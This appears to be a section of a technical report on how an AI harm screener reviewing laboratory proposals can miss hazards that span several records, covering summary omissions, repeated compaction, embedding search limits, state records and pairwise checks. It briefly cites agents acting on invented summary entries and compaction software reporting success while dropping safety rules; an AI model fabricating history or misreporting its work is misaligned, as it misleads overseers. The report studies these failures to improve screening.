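Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarize the doctor's notes from 100 emergency visits. The median length was about 800 words for the notes and 235 for the summaries. Reviewers found that 47% of the summaries left out clinically relevant information, while only 10% contained an inaccuracy. The most common omissions were abnormal findings from the physical examination, followed by scans, symptoms and details of treatment such as specialist consultations. Some summaries also left out a patient's antibiotics, a known blood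 clot in the lung or any mention of allergies.

A physician rated the potential harm of each omission from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.67. Two omissions, a stroke alert and an eye pressure measurement, scored 4, which means potential for permanent harm. The low average is reassuring for these patients, but less so for omissions that become harmful only in combination with something else. An omitted allergy does no harm until someone prescribes the drug, so a physician rating the omission alone has to guess what future doctors will do. Similarly, someone who didn't yet know about the ethanol in record 212 would give the acid a low score.

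Doctors reported a similar pattern when they tested a summarizing tool on recent patient records before its deployment. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 chart summaries. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary didn't mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarized notes did. Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect than invented information, so the 46 reports may well be an undercount.

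However, the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, and 27 comments concerned technical limits such as this one. Some of the missing information was therefore lost to truncation before the model summarized anything.

The omission rate was lower for AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5% of 356 drafts that doctors checked, usually on the same day. Seven drafts (2%) had an omission that the doctor considered a serious risk if left uncorrected. Unlike a doctor who has just seen the patient, a screener can't fill in what happened at record 212 from memory.

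None of these rates can be applied directly to experiment histories. The models and tools date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may omit less from the same text. But the task was also much easier, because Williams and colleagues' summaries were more than a quarter as long as the notes, while fitting the 300,000-token W7 history into 10,000 tokens means cutting it to a thirtieth of its length.

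It is also unclear whether people would write more complete summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that clinicians who compared 292 pairs of summaries in a Dutch hospital rated the AI summaries as less complete than the physicians' but about equally correct. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that GPT-4 was less likely than clinicians to omit important information from summaries of simulated primary care records. A laboratory therefore can't assume that having a person write the summaries would fix the problem.

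Summaries can also contain things that never happened. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed agent runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent acted on an entry in its summary, and 22 of those entries had no support in the agent's observations. If a summary of the W7 history wrongly included "W7 emptied and rinsed," the screener would have a reason to approve the ethanol even if it still had both real records.

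### Summaries of summaries

In a long project, the software compacts the history many times, and each new summary builds on the last. A record has to survive every round to reach the screener. Suppose each round preserves a given record with probability 0.9. The record then survives five rounds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If losses are independent, the probability that two records both survive five rounds is

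$$0.9^5 \times 0.9^5 = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

A summarizer that keeps nine records in ten each round would lose at least one of the hazard's two records about two times in three over five rounds. To keep both records through all five rounds 95% of the time, it would have to preserve each one with probability 0.995 per round.

Older records go through more rounds than newer ones. If the software compacts the W7 history after every 200 records, record 212 goes through four rounds by record 1,000 and record 640 goes through two. The probability that both survive is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. People usually record a bottle's contents before anyone reseals it, so in this case the record with the more dangerous fact is also more likely to be dropped.

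Experiments have found that repeated compaction loses a lot of information. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) tested an agent that read a long document containing twelve facts and periodically compacted its memory. When each summary overwrote the memory, the agent recalled only 33% to 56% of the facts at the end, and did worst when it compacted most often. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds.

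Facts can also disappear all at once. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent saw ten facts once, including a rollback deadline, before the researchers deleted the file that contained them. After that, 106 of the agent's summaries included none of the ten. Then one of the agent's own searches happened to turn up the facts again. The next two summaries included all ten, but the one after that included none.

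The figure of 0.35 assumes that surviving earlier rounds doesn't make a step more likely to survive the next one, but Salle and colleagues' results suggest that it does. Their first summaries left out about 31% of the rules. If every later summary had lost another 31% of the remaining rules, about 2.9 of the three rules would have been missing by the tenth. The actual number was 1.93, even though Claude Opus 4.6, which kept the most rules, usually finished before writing a tenth summary. Rules that survived the first few rounds were probably more likely to survive the later ones.

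Suppose a summarizer always keeps the 90% of records that look important and always drops the other 10%. The average survival rate after one round is 0.9, as before. After five rounds it is still 0.9 instead of 0.59, because the summarizer dropped everything it was going to drop in the first round. A record of a fire would survive all five rounds, but a routine cap change is probably in the 10% and would be dropped in the first. The consistent choices in the 2025 salience study suggest that real summarizers are closer to this model than to one that drops records at random each round. If so, 0.35 is too low for two striking records and far too high for W7.

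Whether one record survives may also depend on whether the other does. The chance that both survive is higher if the summarizer keeps or deletes the whole topic of waste, and lower if the summary has a strict length limit, so that keeping one record leaves less room for the other.

A record can also lose detail gradually. "Nitric acid residue in W7" might become "acid waste in W7" in the second summary and "waste in W7" in the third. "Acid waste" is still a useful warning, but a weaker one, since many other acids don't react violently with ethanol. A test that only checks whether the summary still mentions the bottle would miss this loss.

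Keeping the original records prevents losses from building up, because a later reader can go back to them. *What to Keep, What to Forget* also tested an agent that could retrieve the original text after each compaction, and it recalled about 95% of the facts however often it compacted. But the test ended with questions about the same twelve facts, so the agent knew what to look for. A screener reviewing a proposal to discard an ethanol rinse has to work out for itself that it should search the records for acid.

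## Why does similarity search miss the other half of a hazard?

A laboratory that keeps all 1,000 original records still has to choose which ones the screener reads. Search software usually compares each record with the proposal and fetches the closest matches. This works well for finding earlier experiments of the same type but badly for W7, because the two records that make the ethanol rinse dangerous hardly resemble it.

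### From text to a ranked list

*Top-k retrieval* means fetching the k stored records that score as most similar to a query. With embeddings, it takes four steps:

1. When someone adds a record, an embedding model computes the record's embedding, also called its vector, and the software stores it.
2. When a proposal arrives, the model turns it into a vector of the same length.
3. The software compares the proposal's vector q with each record's vector m, usually by *cosine similarity*:

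$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\|q\| \, \|m\|}$$

4. The software ranks the records by this score and gives the screener the text of the top k.

The numerator is the same sum of products that attention uses to compare a query with a key. Dividing it by both vectors' lengths gives 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

For proposal 1,001, "discard ethanol rinse into W7", the ranking might look like this. The scores are invented.

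| Record | Similarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 958: discarded ethanol rinse into W9 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 871: rinsed flask with ethanol, rinse into W4 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Ten more ethanol rinses | 0.90 to 0.81 | 3 to 12 |
| 212: emptied nitric acid residue into W7 | 0.64 | 31 |
| 640: replaced vented cap on W7 with sealed cap | 0.47 | 118 |

If k is 10, the screener reads ten records of ethanol rinses and nothing about W7. Records 212 and 640 mention the bottle, but the search misses them because a bottle number adds little to a text's meaning and most of the proposal is about ethanol and rinsing.

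For a history of this size, raising k to 118 or more easily solves the problem. At 300 tokens per record, that is about 35,000 tokens. But if the history had 100,000 records and the cap had the same relative rank, the screener would need 11,800 records, or about 3.5 million tokens.

Similarity also ignores time, so a search may find the acid but miss a later record of someone emptying the bottle.

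### Ten safe rinses

Similar records can also do harm by reassuring the screener. Suppose it starts with a harm estimate of 5% because W7's contents are unknown, and gives this estimate about as much weight as a record of one accident in 20 disposals. It then reads about ten ethanol rinses that all went well. If it counts them as ten more trials of the same thing, the record becomes one accident in 30, and the estimate falls to 3.3%. If the threshold for rejection is 4%, these ten records change the decision from rejection to approval.

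The ten safe rinses went into other bottles, so they shouldn't count as evidence that W7 is safe. By Bayes' rule, evidence should change the probability that W7 is dangerous only if it is more or less likely when W7 is dangerous than when it is safe. The search would have returned the same ten successes whether or not W7 held acid, so the estimate should stay at 5%. Ten safe rinses into W7 itself would be better evidence, unless they all came before record 212.

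Search results also skew toward good outcomes, because laboratories repeat the procedures that worked. Before the Texas Tech explosion, the students had used their procedure successfully, so a similarity search would probably have returned those successes and supported going ahead.

One precaution is to tell the screener that the software picked these records for their similarity, and ask it to list how each one differs from the proposal. For the ethanol rinses, the main difference is the bottle, which raises the question of what W7 contains.

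### One date out of two

*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from the law of evidence. An item is *relevant* if it bears on the question, and a set of items is *sufficient* if someone could work out the answer from the whole set. For the ethanol rinse, a sufficient set contains the records of the acid and the cap, and any later record of a change to either. This standard is easier to meet than the one for summaries, because the set has to serve only one proposal.

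One example comes from LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. A user asked how many days a remote camera shutter release took to arrive. The user had mentioned ordering it on February 5 in one conversation and receiving it on February 10 in another. The search returned the message about the order, along with other messages about photography, but ranked the message about the arrival too low to include it. The AI system then gave an answer about selling an old tripod.

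The search in that example matched words, but embedding search has the same problem. Li and colleagues measured how often each method found at least one message containing part of the answer, and how often the messages it retrieved were together sufficient to answer the question, as judged by language models that knew the correct answer. Embedding search found at least one such message for 82.2% of the questions, but only 38.0% of its retrieved sets were sufficient. Word matching found one for 64.8%, and 48.0% of its sets were sufficient. A laboratory that checks only whether its search returns something useful would therefore prefer embedding search, even though its results are more often incomplete.

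Their remedy, called Budgeted Flat Reconstruction, has two stages. In the first, the software fetches more candidates than usual, and a language model lists the facts the answer requires, such as an order date and an arrival date. The model then picks the smallest group of candidates that covers the list. In the second stage, the software searches for more records. It searches with the original question and with the name of a person in the question, and it looks for other messages from the same conversation as a record it has already found. It stops after three rounds, six searches or 30 new records.

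This raised judged accuracy on LongMemEval-S from 72.4% with word matching to 82.2%. Embedding search scored 68.6%. On questions about time, like the one about the delivery, accuracy rose from 65.4% with word matching to 84.2%.

The first stage alone scored only 70.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from further searching, and the simplest form of that scored 81.6%, almost as high as the full method. It submits the same question again and takes the next eight results, up to three times, which amounts to using a larger k. On LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations, this version gave the model 34 messages on average, compared with 10 after the first stage. The 81.6% score suggests that a larger k can recover records that rank just below the cutoff, but it is weaker evidence that it would recover one at rank 118.

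Even with the full method, only 65% of the sets were sufficient. Accuracy was higher, perhaps partly because the grading instructions said to be generous to any answer that touched on the right topic. On the 33 LoCoMo questions that required linking several facts, one version found all the marked evidence for only four questions and the other for only six. Li and colleagues report that, without the correct answer, estimates of whether a set was sufficient were too unreliable to decide when to stop, so the software stops when its budget runs out. A screener also can't reliably tell when it has enough evidence.

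### Searching for the remainder

Ordinary ranking scores each record separately, so ten copies of one fact can fill the top ten results. *Recall What Is Missing* (Feng and Fan, 2026) describes MemPursuit, which scores each record by what it adds to those already chosen. It uses only the vectors the search has already computed and needs no language model.

MemPursuit first picks the record most similar to the query. It then works out which part of the query's vector the chosen records don't account for, called the *residual*:

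$$r = f(q) - \sum_{m \in S} \alpha_m f(m)$$

Here f(q) is the query's vector, S is the set of records chosen so far, and f(m) is the vector of record m. The weights α are never negative and add up to one, and the software sets them to make the residual r as short as possible. It then chooses the record with the largest f(m) · r. After each choice, it recalculates all the weights and the residual.

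In a two-dimensional example, the query is (0.8, 0.6), record A is (1, 0), record B is (0, 1), and A′ is a near-copy of A at about (0.995, −0.1). Their similarities to the query are 0.80 for A, 0.74 for A′ and 0.60 for B, so ordinary top-2 retrieval returns A and its near-copy. MemPursuit also starts with A, which leaves a residual of (−0.2, 0.6). Against this residual, A′ scores −0.26 and B scores 0.6, so MemPursuit picks B.

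On LoCoMo, Feng and Fan had ordinary ranking and MemPursuit each choose ten memories from the same 200 candidates. MemPursuit's ten memories covered every conversation session containing needed evidence for 84.5% of questions, compared with 77.1% for ordinary ranking, and accuracy was 7.2 percentage points higher. In one LongMemEval case, the question was how much older a user's grandmother was than the user. Ordinary ranking returned repeated mentions of the grandmother's 75th birthday and left the user's age at rank 11, just below the cutoff. MemPursuit picked the user's age sixth.

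It might help with W7 too. Once the software has chosen one ethanol rinse, the bottle number could be a large part of what remains of the proposal, so records 212 and 640 would rank higher. But the residual is what is left of the query, so it can only lead to things that the proposal mentions or implies. If record 640 said "replaced all caps in cabinet 3", the residual wouldn't help the search find it.

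Feng and Fan also prove that MemPursuit collects every needed fact before it repeats any, but their proof assumes that each needed record is more similar to the query than any irrelevant one. The W7 history violates this assumption because the earlier ethanol rinses are irrelevant but most similar to the query.

Another approach is to score whole sets of records. Song and Lee (2026), in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, trained a model on questions for which people had marked the necessary passages. They made worse sets by adding irrelevant passages, removing necessary ones or doing both. The model learned to score a complete set with some irrelevant passages above an incomplete set with none, which is also the right ranking for safety screening. Thirty candidate passages can form more than a billion different sets, so a fast, rough model first searches for promising sets and a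 slower model ranks the best of them.

In all six comparisons, this led to more correct answers than scoring passages one at a time, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. It used an average of 3.5 passages per question instead of five. The relative advantage tended to grow when fewer of the necessary passages were directly connected to the question. That trend is encouraging for hazards like W7, although the model can only combine passages that an ordinary search has already found. A laboratory would also need many examples of known dangerous combinations to train the model, and most laboratories have few.

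### How far down the missing records are

In Feng and Fan's worked cases, the missing memory ranked between 11th and 41st, so a somewhat larger k would have retrieved it. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) found many records much farther away.

One study tested similarity search on LongMemEval questions that need several separate memories, from histories averaging 487 messages. Each search could return up to six messages. The study repeated each search many times with random messages removed from the history, so that lower-ranked messages could move up. Even so, 61 of the 113 necessary messages (54%) never appeared in the results. On LoCoMo, 67% never appeared. If a search missed each record 54% of the time and the misses were independent, it would find both halves of a pair about 21% of the time.

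Finding only some of the evidence helped little. The share of correct answers stayed near 0.2 until the search returned every necessary message, then jumped to 0.73.

Behnam and Wang also tested Mem0, a memory system already in practical use, with an average of 291 stored memories. It returned 20 results per search but never found 28% of the necessary memories. These missed memories had a median rank of 139, near the middle of the list, so the similarity score ranked them about as well as a random order would. Finding half of them would have required fetching 138 memories, and finding 90% would have required 286, nearly the whole store.

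Some memory systems also delete memories that haven't improved their answers. A memory that the search never returns can't improve an answer, so it looks useless even if it's important. Behnam and Wang tested a policy that estimated each memory's usefulness by adding it to the store or removing it, and found that the policy marked necessary memories for deletion about as often as random selection would. A laboratory that cleaned up its history this way could delete the acid record because the search had always missed it.

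### Are the vectors too small?

A single vector can hold only so much information, and this sets a mathematical limit on similarity search. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider n documents and a search that returns k of them. They require that for every possible set of k documents, some query must rank exactly that set first, with each of its members scoring at least 2γ higher than any other document. They prove that vectors of d numbers can do this only if

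$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side is the number of different sets of k documents. Each set needs its own query vector, and the vectors for any two sets must be at least 2γ apart. A d-dimensional space can fit only a limited number of such vectors, just as a box can hold only so many balls.

With γ = 0.1, embeddings of 1,000 records need at least 6 dimensions for a search to be able to return every pair, 23 for every set of ten and 135 for every set of a hundred. Common embedding models use between 384 and 4,096 dimensions. These minimums are lower bounds, and Weller and colleagues show that the true requirement is higher. For pairs from 100 documents, the bound is 4 dimensions, but vectors they optimized directly for the task needed more than 18. Extrapolating from such tests, they estimate that 768 dimensions would be enough for all pairs from 1.7 million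 documents. The limit could matter for searching the web, but it doesn't explain why a search of 1,000 records would miss the W7 pair.

Their experiments with real models are more worrying. They wrote 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and asked 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with exactly two correct documents. The best embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. With only 46 documents, no model consistently returned both correct ones in its top 20, although 12 dimensions are enough to represent that task perfectly.

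Other methods did much better. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read all 46 documents and answered all 1,000 questions correctly. BM25, a standard word-matching method, was nearly perfect on the full set. But when Weller and colleagues replaced words in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by nearly 90%, while one embedding model's fell by 39%.

An exact search for "W7" finds records 212 and 640 regardless of how similar they are to the proposal. It misses records where someone wrote "the acid waste bottle" instead, so it makes sense for laboratories to run both exact and similarity searches.

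Similarity search can miss correct documents even when the vectors are large enough. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, found that the main weakness is in turning the query into a vector. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, used the known correct documents to calculate a query vector that would rank them as high as possible. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, these query vectors could find at least 95% of the correct documents. The query vectors that embedding models produced rarely found more than 50%.

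More training helped only with familiar queries. On the questions about people's tastes, a model with 4 billion parameters learned its training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new ones. Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good query encoding can exist but be practically impossible to learn from averages over training data. Their proof uses parity, like the earlier example of the two wall switches.

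An alternative is to give each text several vectors, often one per token, and match each part of the query separately. A model of this type found 99.8% of the correct documents for the new questions about tastes. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proves that for some search tasks, single vectors would have to be exponentially large, while multiple vectors of moderate size are enough. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) argues that for the task Weller and colleagues studied, the dimension needed for the best possible quality grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The two results cover different tasks, and neither suggests that vector size is the likely problem in a 1,000-record history.

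Some query vector would probably rank the acid and the cap first for W7. Calculating that vector from "discard ethanol rinse into W7" would require knowing that ethanol is dangerous with nitric acid and that a sealed bottle can burst. An embedding model trained to place similar texts close together is unlikely to make that connection.

### Search for the hazard instead

Almost all of these tests use questions that mention the information to be retrieved. For example, "How many days did the shutter release take to arrive?" names the item and implies the order and arrival dates. A proposal names materials, equipment and actions, but seldom the hazard. The methods should therefore do worse on proposals than on questions, except where a shared label like "W7" makes up for the missing mention of the hazard.

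Before searching, a language model can use the chemistry it learned in training to turn the proposal into questions. It lists the ways the proposal could go wrong and what would have to be true for each harm to happen. For the ethanol rinse, the first question might be, "What must not already be in this bottle?" The answer includes nitric acid and other strong oxidizers, so the software searches for "nitric acid or other oxidizer added to W7." Record 212, which ranked 31st when the search used the original proposal, should now rank at or near the top. The second question might be whether gas could escape, and a search for "W7 cap, closed or vented" should find record 640.

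This *hazard-led search* can also find records that share no words with the proposal. In the earlier ventilation example, a competent model would list vapor buildup as a danger and search for ventilation problems, which should lead to record 880.

The first stage of Budgeted Flat Reconstruction also lists the facts that an answer requires, but it uses the list only to choose among candidates that an ordinary search has already found. Li and colleagues tried a version that also searched for whatever still seemed to be missing. On LoCoMo, it found at least one marked piece of evidence for 73.0% of the questions, compared with 73.5% for the fixed series of searches. That is slightly discouraging, but this measure gives full credit for finding the order without the arrival, so it can't show whether the extra searches completed more sets.

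Top-k retrieval always returns k records, even when nothing in the history fits. If nobody put acid into W7, a search for acid in W7 will return records of acid in W3 and W5, and a careless screener may raise a false alarm. The software can set a minimum score, as Behnam and Wang did, or require the bottle number to match exactly. An empty result doesn't prove the bottle is safe, because someone may have described the acid differently or never recorded it.

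Better searching can't make up for an incomplete list of hazards. Suppose the model lists the right hazard 90% of the time and, when it does, the searches find both records 95% of the time. The screener then gets both records in about 86% of cases, and perfect searches would raise this only to 90%.

The list is most likely to omit hazards that depend on something nobody thinks to question. For example, record 455 might say that someone refilled the squeeze bottle labeled "ethanol" with acetone. The next proposal is to clean a polycarbonate vacuum chamber with ethanol from that bottle. Acetone weakens polycarbonate, so the chamber could crack and collapse under vacuum. A model that lists the dangers of ethanol will search for flames, hot surfaces and incompatible residues, but probably not for evidence that the bottle contains something else.

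A search for every record that mentions an item in the proposal would find record 455, because it mentions the squeeze bottle, but would miss the ventilation record. A laboratory should therefore run both searches and give the screener the combined results. They would still miss a record that mentions none of the items and concerns a hazard that isn't on the list. Finding such a record would require comparing the proposal with every record.

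## Which ways of keeping records preserve dangerous combinations?

Comparing every proposal with every record takes a lot of computation if the software starts from scratch each time, but much of the work doesn't depend on the proposal and can be done beforehand. For example, somebody can note what bottle W7 contains on the day the acid goes in, and keep that note up to date.

### A record of the current state

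A *structured state record* lists a laboratory's containers, instruments, materials and rooms, with the current value of a few fixed fields for each. When a new record arrives, a person or a model asks what it changed and updates the fields. After 1,000 records, the entry for W7 might look like this:

| Field | Current value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | nitric acid residue, strength unknown | record 212 |
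| Volume | unknown | none |
| Cap | sealed | record 640 |
| Last emptied | no record | none |

The screener reads these four lines with the proposal and learns that ethanol is about to go into a sealed bottle of nitric acid. It doesn't have to open any of the 1,000 records. If someone had emptied and cleaned the bottle in record 700, the first line would read "empty" and the screener could approve the rinse.

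Recording what a step changed is easier than predicting whether the change will matter, which a summarizer has to do. Someone can record that W7 has a sealed cap without foreseeing the ethanol. A state record can also keep a running total of quantities. Sixty rinses of 40 milliliters nearly fill a 2.5-liter bottle, although the entry for each rinse shows only 40 milliliters.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, tested something close to this design. Each of their puzzles contains 700 memos with 2,500 statements about people, organizations and objects. Exactly 15 memos conflict with the others, but no conflict is visible in one memo alone. For example, one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another puts her on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third puts the course's teacher on Friday at 2 p.m. An answer counts only if it names all 15 memos and no others. With the same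 model, GPT-5.6-sol, the results depended heavily on how the software handled the memos:

| Method | Correct answers | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Build a table of facts, check it with a script | 100% | $0.58 |
| Split the memos among many model calls | 92% | $7.23 |
| Read everything at once | 44% | $1.17 |
| Search files and reread repeatedly | 10% | $3.11 |
| Similarity search | 6% | $2.77 |

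The fact table was the most accurate and cheapest method. But the model knew what kind of conflict to look for when it built the table, and a script could check the facts without any knowledge of chemistry. The method also needs a capable model. Qwen3.8-27B solved 14% of the puzzles with the same software. When the task was to find everyone who meets several conditions, GPT-5.6-sol did worse with this software (42%) than by reading everything at once (58%).

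A state record can go wrong if the model misses an update. If the model catches 98% of changes, the record will have both W7 facts right about 96% of the time, but an error stays in the record until someone notices it. One safeguard is to compare the record with the real laboratory. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes a simulated copy of a laboratory, which the system continually updates with new physical observations. A safety agent tests scenarios in the copy and sets limits that every command to the physical equipment must stay within.

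### Small changes to a tank

The other weakness is that someone must choose the fields beforehand. Chemical plants have long experience with this problem. They use a procedure called *management of change*, in which someone reviews and authorizes a change before anyone makes it. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Introduction to Management of Change*, the procedure also includes telling affected staff and updating the plant's documents.

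AIChE's *Several Small Changes Can Add Up to a Big Problem* (2018) describes how several changes combined to create a hazard in a 70-cubic-meter tank of acrylic acid at a plant in Himeji, Japan. The plant originally ran the tank full and pumped acid from the bottom to the top, which mixed and cooled it. Later, the plant lowered the normal level below the cooling coil and returned the acid through a nozzle near the bottom. It also switched the heating around the feed pipe from hot water to steam, and removing a steam trap made the temperature hard to control.

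In September 2012, the plant stopped drawing acid from the tank so it could test other equipment, and the tank filled to its old level. The acid above the coil was now warm, and nothing mixed or cooled it. It reacted with itself, heated up further and exploded, killing a firefighter and injuring 36 people.

In this report's terms, the test was the proposal and the earlier changes were the records. A state record with fields for the heating, the coil and the return nozzle would have shown that the top of a full tank had no cooling. That might not have been enough, because the people running the plant hadn't recognized that one of the acid's reactions could produce dangerous heat. The tank also had no temperature indicator, so a temperature field would have been blank.

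AIChE advises plants to identify all small changes and analyze the risk to the whole system. A reviewer should therefore assess each change together with all the others made since the original design, because each may look minor when compared only with the day before.

Some changes never reach a reviewer. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, warns that records of gradual changes may be missing, incomplete or scattered, and that staff may come to accept the new conditions as normal. It recommends walking through the plant and comparing it with the diagrams and procedures. A laboratory could check its waste bottles against its records in the same way once a month.

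### Summaries that treat rules and events differently

A laboratory that relies on ordinary summaries can at least have the software handle different kinds of content differently. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 shorten 20 real sets of instructions for AI agents, halving their length five times in a row. They told the model to keep every safety rule word for word, but only 53% of the rules survived the first round and 10% survived all five.

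Their alternative first sorts every item into one of five types. It keeps safety rules and step-by-step procedures word for word, shortens factual beliefs and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders. A final check looks for each rule in the result and restores any that are missing. If the rules and procedures don't fit, the software reports the result as unsafe. This method preserved 96% of the rules over five rounds. Without the check, the software reported complete success on the tightest cases while dropping an average of 57% of the rules.

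The 96% excludes rules that the sorting model didn't recognize as rules. On 200 medical cases, the method preserved 95.5% of the safety constraints, compared with 81.0% for Sonnet's summaries. But keeping only the beginning of the text preserved 93.5%, which was statistically no worse.

For experiment histories, the main problem is the choice of record types. Zerhoudi and colleagues class past events as records that can be discarded, which is sensible for "refactored the login module yesterday" but dangerous for "put a sealed cap on W7 yesterday." Reworded as "W7 has a sealed cap," the same fact becomes a belief, which the software shortens but doesn't drop. Whether the software could drop a record would therefore depend on how someone phrased it.

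Their preferred sorting method partly avoids this. They ask whether removing an item from everything the agent knows would make some action unsafe. When they wrote safety rules as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin," this question identified 90% of them, compared with 62% when they asked directly for the type.

In principle, the question is well suited to finding dangerous combinations, because the model must consider each item together with the rest. But the model answers it only once, when the item arrives, so record 212 would get its label 428 entries before anyone sealed the bottle. A laboratory could repeat the sorting whenever something changes, or add a sixth type for events that alter a container or an instrument and preserve those exactly. However, a 10,000-token summary has room for only 33 full records of 300 tokens each, so most of these events would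 have to become short lines in a state record.

### Checking a summary against its source

Sorting doesn't prevent a summary from including things that never happened. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* traced failed agent runs to such fabrications and describes a remedy called Source-Judged Compaction. After a model writes a summary, the software splits it into entries and fetches seemingly related passages from the original outputs. The decision model Jev then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary, and the software deletes every entry that scores below 0.5.

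The test covered 168 tasks with simulated apps and 95 office tasks, each with two agent models and three runs per task. The share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The judge cost less than $2 per 1,000 tasks.

If a summary invented "W7 emptied and rinsed," this check would probably delete the entry. But it can't restore anything the summary left out, and it can remove true entries. By the researchers' own measurement, it kept only 64.2% of the entries that had a source. Supported entries were also correct only slightly more often than unsupported ones (92.2% versus 90.6%). And because the previous summary counts as a source, an invented entry that gets past the judge once can serve as its own source in the next round.

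A harm screener has more need of the opposite check. A model would determine whether the summary accounts for each original record that changed something. At Jev's price of $0.042 per million input tokens, checking all 1,000 W7 records against a 10,000-token summary would cost about two cents.

### Searching the raw log with code

Another option is to leave the log unchanged and let the screener work through it with code. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the software stores the long input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length and opening text. The model then writes code that searches the text, splits it and sends pieces to further model calls. The results go into other variables, so a short loop can launch thousands of calls without filling the model's context window.

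The code can also follow a chain of records. If record 640 mentions only cabinet 3, the model can first find the record showing W7 in that cabinet and then search for "cabinet 3."

On a task where the answer depends on nearly all pairs of entries in a 32,000-token text, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.1 out of 100 to between 58 and 76, depending on how many levels of recursive calls it could use. The average cost rose from $0.16 to between $0.33 and $0.39. But the questions specified which pairs to look for, whereas a screener has to work out what makes two records dangerous.

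Later results are mixed. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with other models, using 20 questions per condition. On the harder test, Kimi K2's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 60% with recursion. DeepSeek v3.2's rose from 0% to 42.1%, but it scored 0% without recursion because its answers were in the wrong format. On simple lookups, recursion increased DeepSeek's time per question from 3.6 to 89 seconds and lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85%.

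Better tools and training seem to help. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) gave each subordinate call its own files, code and planning tools. GPT-5 scored 81.4% on a long-text test with this setup, compared with 71.8% with an ordinary coding agent. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) found that models trained to use recursion on short tasks could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer. This is encouraging for laboratories because their histories keep growing.

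Splitting the log can also put the two parts of a hazard in different model calls. The call that reads records 201 to 300 will probably report the acid, but nothing in records 601 to 700 shows that the cap matters, so the call that reads them may leave it out. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a model read every document twice. In the first round, the model notes what each document contributes to the question. In the second, it rereads each original document alongside the notes on all the others. When it rereads record 640, the notes would show that W7 contains nitric acid, which makes the cap worth reporting.

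The model chooses the fields for a table only after the note-taking rounds, then fills them in from the originals, so nobody has to guess the fields beforehand. On questions about large document collections, this method scored 70.6%, compared with 50.8% for the next best and 27.4% for recursion with the same model. Without the note-taking rounds, it scored 52.6%. However, using fewer rounds reduced accuracy only slightly, so the second reading may matter only for unusual cases like W7. On a second benchmark, the method answered only 33.7% of the questions that required a chain of evidence, though this was still the best result.

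### Checking every combination

The most thorough design is to check every combination separately. With 1,000 records, there are 1,000 ways to add one record to the proposal, 499,500 ways to add two and about 166 million ways to add three.

The table below gives the cost of screening one proposal, counting only the text the model reads. It assumes 300 tokens for each record, 300 for the proposal, 100 for instructions and 5,000 for a state record. The lower price is Jev's, and the higher is about what Tirmazi and colleagues' calculation implies for Claude Fable 5.

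| What the model reads | Input tokens | At $0.042 per million | At $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| State record | 5,000 | under $0.001 | $0.05 |
| Full history, once | 300,000 | $0.01 | $3 |
| Each record with the proposal | 700,000 | $0.03 | $7 |
| Each pair with the proposal | 500 million | $21 | $5,000 |
| Each triple with the proposal | 216 billion | $9,100 | $2.2 million |

Checking all pairs with a model that needs little compute is feasible for an experiment that will occupy a laboratory for a day. But doubling the length of the history roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check, and checking all triples is infeasible for nearly any experiment.

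False alarms are a bigger obstacle than the price. If the model wrongly flags one harmless pair in a thousand, it will flag about 500 pairs for every harmless proposal. To limit false alarms to one harmless proposal in ten, it could wrongly flag only about one pair in 4.7 million, assuming errors are independent. Real errors will cluster, because a model that flags nitric acid too readily may flag many of the 999 pairs that include record 212. A person could dismiss those flags together, but might dismiss the real hazard with them.

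A stronger model could review the 500 flagged pairs for about $5. Even if it dismissed 99% of the false alarms, five would remain for each proposal. Two stages also create two chances to miss a real hazard, so if each catches 95%, together they catch about 90%.

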